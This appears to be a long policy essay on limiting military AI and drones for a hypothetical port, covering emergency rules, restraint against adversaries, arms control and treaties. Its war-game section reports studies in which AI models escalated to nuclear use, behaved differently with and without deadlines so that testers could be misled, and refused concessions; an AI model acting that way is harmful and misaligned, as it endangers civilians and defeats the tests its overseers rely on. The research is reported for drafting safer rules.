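Some of these bans were weaker than they looked. The first covered only tracking "based solely" on protected activity, so an agency could avoid it by adding a second reason for tracking a protester. Directive 3000.09 still governed autonomous weapons. But outsiders could at least read the list of bans and count the waivers.

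NSM-25 lasted 19 months, until one sentence in NSPM-11 rescinded it "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. The White House argued that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The replacement still forbids censorship and unlawful surveillance, but Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that it sets up no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce those bans. Conduct that other laws forbid remains illegal. Congress had also declared, in a defence act of December 2024, that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. That declaration survived because it is part of a statute, but it is a statement of policy and contains little that anyone can enforce.

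Voluntary limits are even easier to remove. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Google's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven targeting software, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it deleted that promise from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Google's James Manyika argued in a blog post that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Their argument is a serious one, but no customer, court or legislature had to agree to the change, and the employees who had won the pledge had no right to block its removal.

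### When delay counts as a risk

Pressure can also weaken rules without changing their text. Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 requires that signed reasons for any refusal go to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. It also treats delay as a risk in itself. According to ExecutiveGov, each approval step must have an owner, a deadline and a route for appeals, and if an office does not answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's front office. Vincent reported that the corrected version of 5 November has officials record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

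Much of this is good administration. Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases in growing numbers, and an office that loses an application for two months can get people killed without anyone noticing. Written reasons also help later auditors. But the record could be one-sided. If the port files every refusal as a risk of inaction, it should also file every accident and near miss under the name of whoever approved the system, so that reviewing officials see both kinds of mistake.

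The memo also introduces interim approvals for systems whose tests suggest a low or manageable risk, so that operators can use them while staff finish the paperwork. ExecutiveGov describes these approvals as "interim, conditional or time-limited", which suggests some may have no end date. Staff have less reason to finish the paperwork once a system is in daily use, so an interim approval in the port should lapse after 30 days, and the software lock should enforce that limit.

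### Comparing ways to protect a rule

| Protection | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | One official repeals the rule with a signature | The executive interprets it away or ignores its deadlines |
| Supermajority | A narrow majority repeals the rule | Leaders exclude or frighten their opponents; bad rules also become hard to change |
| Expiry date | An exception continues because nobody acts | Renewal becomes a habit |
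| Automatic review after a waiver | An exception goes unexamined | The reviewers work for the person who granted it |
| Rule that no emergency can suspend | Leaders claim that this crisis is different | Leaders redefine its terms |

Supermajorities and expiry dates both failed as protections in Nazi Germany. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, needed a two-thirds majority and was due to expire after four years. It passed by 444 votes to 94 after the government had arrested or driven out the communist members and filled the building with armed Nazis. A one-party parliament later renewed it. Both protections depend on a legislature that can meet and vote freely, so the port's agents must refuse any order that would keep the council from meeting.

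Expiry dates usually fail less dramatically, through routine renewal. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than four decades. The president holds the emergency powers and can renew the emergency just by giving notice, so the expiry date is hardly a restraint. A vote by people who don't hold the powers is a much better test of whether an exception is still needed.

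Section 702 has such a vote, and the House fought over it in 2026. In April it rejected longer renewals, then agreed to ten more days. On 11 June it voted down another short extension, 198 to 218, and the law lapsed the next day. Little changed, because the statute allows collection to continue until the court's existing certification ends in March 2027, as Shutt explains in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. The delay keeps the country from losing an important source of intelligence overnight, but it also lets Congress miss its own deadline by nine months. An expiry clause should therefore specify what must stop the day after the rule expires.

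### The case for flexibility

Entrenched rules can get people killed when technology changes. The port's interceptors have to stay 50 metres above streets and squares. If attackers switch to drones that fly at 30 metres, a limit meant to protect residents from the interceptors will leave them exposed to the drones. Drones may also get faster. One that flies at 150 metres a second instead of 50 covers the 10 kilometres from the edge of the cameras' range in 67 seconds instead of 200, and a procedure designed for the slower drone may no longer work. NSPM-11's requirement that agencies review their AI guidance every year is sensible for this reason.

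These examples support flexible numerical limits more than flexible prohibitions. But the 50-metre limit exists to enforce the ban on using machines against people on land, so lowering it should require evidence that the interceptors still cannot hit anyone. The port could let its reviewers tighten a technical limit immediately and require a council vote to loosen one. Tightening can also lead to deaths, for instance if reviewers ground half the interceptors, so the council should be able to reverse it within a day.

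### The port's emergency rule

South Africa's constitution is a good model for the time limit. A state of emergency there ends after 21 days unless the lower house of parliament extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60 percent, so a long emergency is harder to extend. The port can use shorter periods because its council can meet in an hour. It also needs few emergency powers. The ordinary rules already let two officers arm the interceptors against an attack, so the port can still defend itself if the emergency lapses by accident.

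The rule could read:

*Three key-holders may declare an emergency when an armed attack is under way or has damaged the port's defences. The emergency ends after 72 hours unless a majority of the council extends it, once, for up to 14 days. Each further extension of up to 14 days requires two-thirds of all councillors. Nobody may declare a new emergency for the same cause without a council vote.*

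*In an emergency, the reviewers may approve software after shortened tests, and the key-holders may close quays and widen the interceptors' patrol area within the port's waters. These changes end with the emergency. No emergency may suspend the limits on force against people, the council's right to meet, the powers of the judges or the keeping of logs.*

*Within 30 days of the emergency's end, the key-holders must publish a report that lists every rule they relaxed, every use of force and every known error. A judge may withhold details that would help an attacker for up to one year, but may not withhold the number of deaths, injuries or unlawful searches. If the report is late, the judges must publish one from their own copy of the log, and until a report appears only the council may declare an emergency.*

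This exception has an end date, unlike the urgent-need waiver in Directive 3000.09. The interceptors can enforce that date because, when the reviewers sign a version of the software after shortened tests, the signature includes the hour when it expires.

Suppose a new type of attack drone gets past the interceptors because their software mistakes it for a large bird. The key-holders declare an emergency, and the reviewers approve an update after six hours of tests instead of the usual two weeks. On the third day, the council's 20 members vote 11 to 9 to extend the emergency. On the seventeenth day, a further extension needs 14 votes but gets 12, so the update expires and the interceptors return to the old software, which still mistakes the drone for a bird. The reviewers can prevent this by starting the full two-week test on the first day and signing the update permanently if it passes. If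 it fails, the port has to either persuade two more councillors to vote for the extension or defend itself with jammers and the older software while the engineers repair the update.

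## Weighing restraint against opponents who do not share it

The group that built the new attack drone can change its software every night without review or a council vote, while the port waits for tests to finish. An institution that limits its own use of force may therefore lose to one that doesn't, and a defeated city cannot protect its residents or their rights.

This objection combines three claims. Limits may slow the port's reactions, leave it with fewer usable weapons, or show an enemy where it won't shoot. The evidence and the remedies differ for each claim.

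### Speed, and the drone war in Ukraine

Some rules do slow the defense. If one officer has to approve every interception, most of a large attack gets through, so the port lets its interceptors fire on uncrewed drones under supervision. The slower rules apply only to force that could kill people.

The best evidence from a real war comes from Ukraine, where both sides jam radio links and pilots often lose control of a drone just before it hits. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that drones able to steer themselves to the target succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones under manual control. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit that needs ten hits would use about 13 drones instead of 67. An army that refused such guidance would be at a serious disadvantage. The port's charter allows it when a person picks the target before the software takes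 over, because the weapon is then semi-autonomous. Both armies also use fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and keeps the pilot in control despite jamming.

Activists say armed forces have used weapons that choose their own targets in a few instances but not widely, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Such limited use after nearly five years of full-scale war in Ukraine suggests that leaving the choice of target to people is not yet a decisive handicap. But it may only mean that the software isn't good enough yet, in which case the handicap will grow as the software improves. Even Ukraine, which has more to lose from a bad rule than almost any other state, was among those that supported or would have accepted a UN protocol on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під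 час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

### Giving up a weapon the enemy keeps

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a worrying precedent. Russia never joined it, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave so that they could use mines if Russia invaded. They had kept the ban while an invasion seemed unlikely. A limit that removes a useful weapon may therefore fail as war approaches, unless people have a reason to keep it whatever the enemy does.

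The port's charter weakens its defense against an outside enemy relatively little. The ban on using machines against people on land would be a disadvantage if attackers came ashore, and the narrow rules on striking outside the port's waters might let some drones through. Neither rule reduces the number of interceptors available against an attack from the sea.

### Limits an enemy can read

Attackers can also use a published charter to plan around its limits. If three key-holders must approve firing on a crewed boat, an attacker can put one person aboard each boat full of explosives. If the port's interceptors must stay above a minimum height over streets, an attacker can fly drones below it.

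Secrecy can solve part of this problem. Residents need to know that the port won't fire on a crowd, but they don't need to know how quickly the key-holders usually answer or which cameras are broken. The port can also buy defences that work without a forbidden shot, such as a floating barrier across the harbour entrance, which stops a boat no matter who is aboard. Some attacks would still succeed because of the rules, especially if the attackers carried hostages, and the charter's drafters should tell residents this.

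### What happened when AI models played war games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found that AI players also exploit restraint. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In the nine games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly announced restraint and kept its word. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost every game it played against another model. In the twelve games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of its eight games against other models.

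At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice.

These results are weak evidence that restraint loses real wars. The rules of the game gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and enough territory won the game, so a restrained player was likely to lose. A real government that used a nuclear weapon might also lose allies and trade. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour matters more to a drafter, because testers who tried it only without deadlines would have thought it safe.

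Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample but simpler decisions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and each chose an actual strike in less than 2 percent.

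A crisis involves many decisions, so even a 2 percent chance of a strike at each one adds up. Over 20 independent decisions, the chance of at least one strike would be 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰). The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The average rate of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, although some of that gap may reflect the countries' real doctrines. The language a model reasons in may matter as well. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where launching was always the winning move, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended it far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

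Neither study shows whether people would have done better, because neither included human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with older models. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China, and three GPT models simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two newer ones were also more likely to let an AI weapon do the targeting. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

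Simple instructions may reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) adapted a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues. In the original game, AI models ran eight countries for 14 simulated days, and all five models tested escalated. When Elbaum and Panter told a small model, Mistral-7B, to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and its nuclear strikes stopped. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. They tested only one model, with ten runs for each setting. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, which matters because a country can avoid escalation by giving in.

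The port can act on these findings without settling how aggressive AI is. Its reviewers should test any agent that advises on force both with and without a countdown. If key-holders ask an agent for advice, they should see its answers from several separate runs, because one run that recommends firing means little if the other four recommend a warning.

### The security dilemma

The port also has to consider how its weapons look to others. In a security dilemma, one side arms for its own safety, the other feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Drones often meet the second condition because a software update can turn an interceptor into an attacker.

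Suppose the port and a neighbouring city each decide whether to buy long-range drones. The port might score the outcomes like this, with higher numbers being better:

| | Neighbour stays short-range | Neighbour buys long-range drones |
|---|---|---|
| Port stays short-range | 10 | 0 |
| Port buys long-range drones | 8 | 4 |

The port does best if both sides hold back and worst if only it does. If the neighbour holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* to the port and arming is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If better barriers and interceptors raise the port's payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 3, restraint is better whenever *p* is above one-third. Good defences can therefore make restraint the better choice even when the neighbour is less likely to hold back, and restraint that the neighbour can see may persuade it to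 hold back too.

Reassuring the neighbour works only if it wants safety. If it wants to seize the port's fuel depot, the port has to rely on its defences.

### How a stronger power could make its restraint believable

Patell and Guest examine an extreme case of the security dilemma, in which the United States might develop AI powerful enough to impose its will on every other country. They are unsure whether this is possible, but rivals that thought it was might attack before the AI was ready. The United States could lower that risk by convincing them that it would never threaten their survival, even if it could.

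A promise made today may not be convincing, partly because the country would gain far more from breaking it once it had such power. Its leaders and their aims may also change by then. Patell and Guest therefore compare promises with measures that require the country to give something up.

In this model, a penalty deters an attack only if it is at least as large as the gain. If a power could gain 100 by attacking but would face a penalty of 60, an aggressive leader would still come out 40 ahead. Money spent beforehand does not deter anyone, because it is gone whether or not the attack happens. An aggressive leader would gladly spend it to look peaceful until the time came to attack.

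They suggest that the United States could soon write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI models' rules, appoint officials with a record of restraint, tell Congress more about secret weapons and give Congress more say over first strikes. The wording of such laws matters. One proposed war powers bill covered combat that involved "members of the armed forces" and lasted more than a week, so a short attack by machines might fall outside it. Similarly, a drone force could escape a German rule that counts soldiers.

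More speculative measures would automatically penalise the United States for attacking. It could keep some of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also install a mechanism to shut down its own military data centres if it struck first. Patell and Guest admit that losing the chips held abroad might not matter to a country that AI had made enormously rich, and a false alarm could disarm a country that had done nothing wrong. They conclude that reassurance is difficult if rivals are certain that the United States will gain such power and abuse it, but more feasible if rivals have doubts, because reassurance then only has to make war look less attractive.

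The port has much less power to give up, so smaller measures might be enough. If it stood to gain 50 million by raiding a neighbour's terminal, it could deposit 60 million with a bank that both cities trust, and lose the money if independent judges found that the port had attacked first.

### Active shields and how to check them

An active shield is a weapon built so that it cannot be used to attack. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1987, and Patell and Guest discuss a version that fires only after sensing an enemy's aggression. Such weapons would ease the security dilemma because a neighbour would have no reason to fear them.

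Deciding when to fire is the hard part. A government that wanted to attack could unlock the shields by flying its own drone at its own harbour to simulate an attack. An enemy could hide the signs of a real attack to keep the shields locked. When the two sides negotiate over what counts as aggression, each has a motive to propose a test it knows how to fool. Patell and Guest think geographical limits would be easier to agree on, because a weapon can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

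Rivals would also have to check that the weapons worked as promised, that nobody had altered them since, and that no ordinary weapons were hidden elsewhere. The shields would reassure nobody if they made up only a small part of the arsenal.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how nuclear inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for predicting an AI model's behaviour. An inspector could check the digital fingerprint of the software in the port's interceptors on Monday, but the port might load another version on Tuesday.

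The port should therefore base any promise to its neighbours on hardware. Visiting engineers could choose five interceptors at random, fly them until their batteries were empty and record the distance. They could also check that the patrol boats have no equipment for launching drones closer to a target. They would learn little about the port's recognition software, which the port has good reason to keep secret. The inspections could still miss hidden drones, because 60 of them fit in a warehouse.

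### Which international rules bind

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the existing law of armed conflict applies to them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. The main talks on regulating them take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Any one of the convention's 128 member states can block a decision.

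Before the review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a rulebook. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that Russia objected to the rules of procedure at the conference, which forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. In the end, the members told a group of experts to draft an instrument within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a text to write but the countries that opposed a binding treaty can still block one in 2028.

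Votes in the UN General Assembly show more about what governments want, since no state has a veto there. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had voted against a similar resolution in December 2024.

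Governments have also made voluntary promises. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. Its measures include testing such systems, having senior officials oversee the riskiest ones and keeping the ability to switch them off. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

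| Instrument | Does it bind? | Who opposes it or stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, everyone fighting a war | Nobody, though states disagree about how it applies |
| Existing protocols on conventional weapons | Yes, the states that joined each one | States that did not join |
| Planned instrument on autonomous weapons | Undecided until 2028 | The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules |
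| General Assembly resolution of 2026 | No | Five states voted against |
| REAIM declaration of 2026 | No | The United States, China and 48 other participants |
| US-led Political Declaration | No | China and Russia, among others |

Jensen and colleagues add that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Even binding treaties can end. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

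The port cannot wait for a treaty, and a city could not join one anyway. The port can copy the rules it likes into its own charter and make local agreements, if its national government allows them.

### Which limits should depend on the neighbours

Treaty law offers a useful way to sort the port's limits. When one side seriously breaks a treaty, the other may often suspend it. But the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for rules that protect people in humanitarian treaties, because a government's breach does not justify harming civilians. Limits on weapons can depend more on what the other side does. Many states that signed the 1925 ban on poison gas reserved the right to reply in kind, and the fear of such a reply probably helped keep gas off Europe's battlefields in the Second World War.

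| Limit | Keep it if rivals do not? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No machine uses force against people on land | Yes | It protects residents from their own leaders |
| Lethal force only as a last resort | Yes | An enemy's crimes do not remove other people's rights |
| Three key-holders approve force against people | Yes | It prevents abuse, and early alerts reduce the delay |
| Tests and logs | Yes | Faulty software endangers the port too |
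| Short-range batteries in the interceptors | Not necessarily | Their main benefit is reassuring neighbours |
| A cap on armed boats and drones | Not necessarily | The port may need more if a neighbour builds more |
| Inspections by a neighbour | Not necessarily | One-sided inspections mostly help the other side plan |

The port should be slow to conclude that a neighbour has cheated. Suppose the neighbour cheats in 10 years out of 100, and an annual inspection catches 90 percent of the cheating but also wrongly reports cheating in 5 percent of honest years. Over the 100 years, the inspections will produce about nine correct reports and four or five false ones, so a third of the reports will be wrong. If a second, independent team with the same accuracy has to confirm each report, about 97 percent of the confirmed reports will be correct. Waiting for that team takes time, but rearming over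 a false report could start the arms race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

The port could adopt this clause:

*No breach by an enemy or neighbour releases the port from a limit that protects people. The council may agree to limit the range or number of the port's armed drones and boats for as long as a named neighbour accepts equal limits and inspections. If two independent inspections find a serious breach, or the neighbour refuses inspection for 30 days, the council may suspend the agreement by majority vote. The port may then match the neighbour's forces but not exceed them.*

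The last sentence needs an exception if several neighbours might attack together, because matching each of them separately would leave the port outnumbered.

The port could keep long-range batteries in a store that the neighbour's inspectors have sealed. If the neighbour cheated, the port could refit its interceptors in a day instead of waiting months for a delivery. The neighbour would find the broken seal at its next visit, so the port could not keep the refit secret for long.
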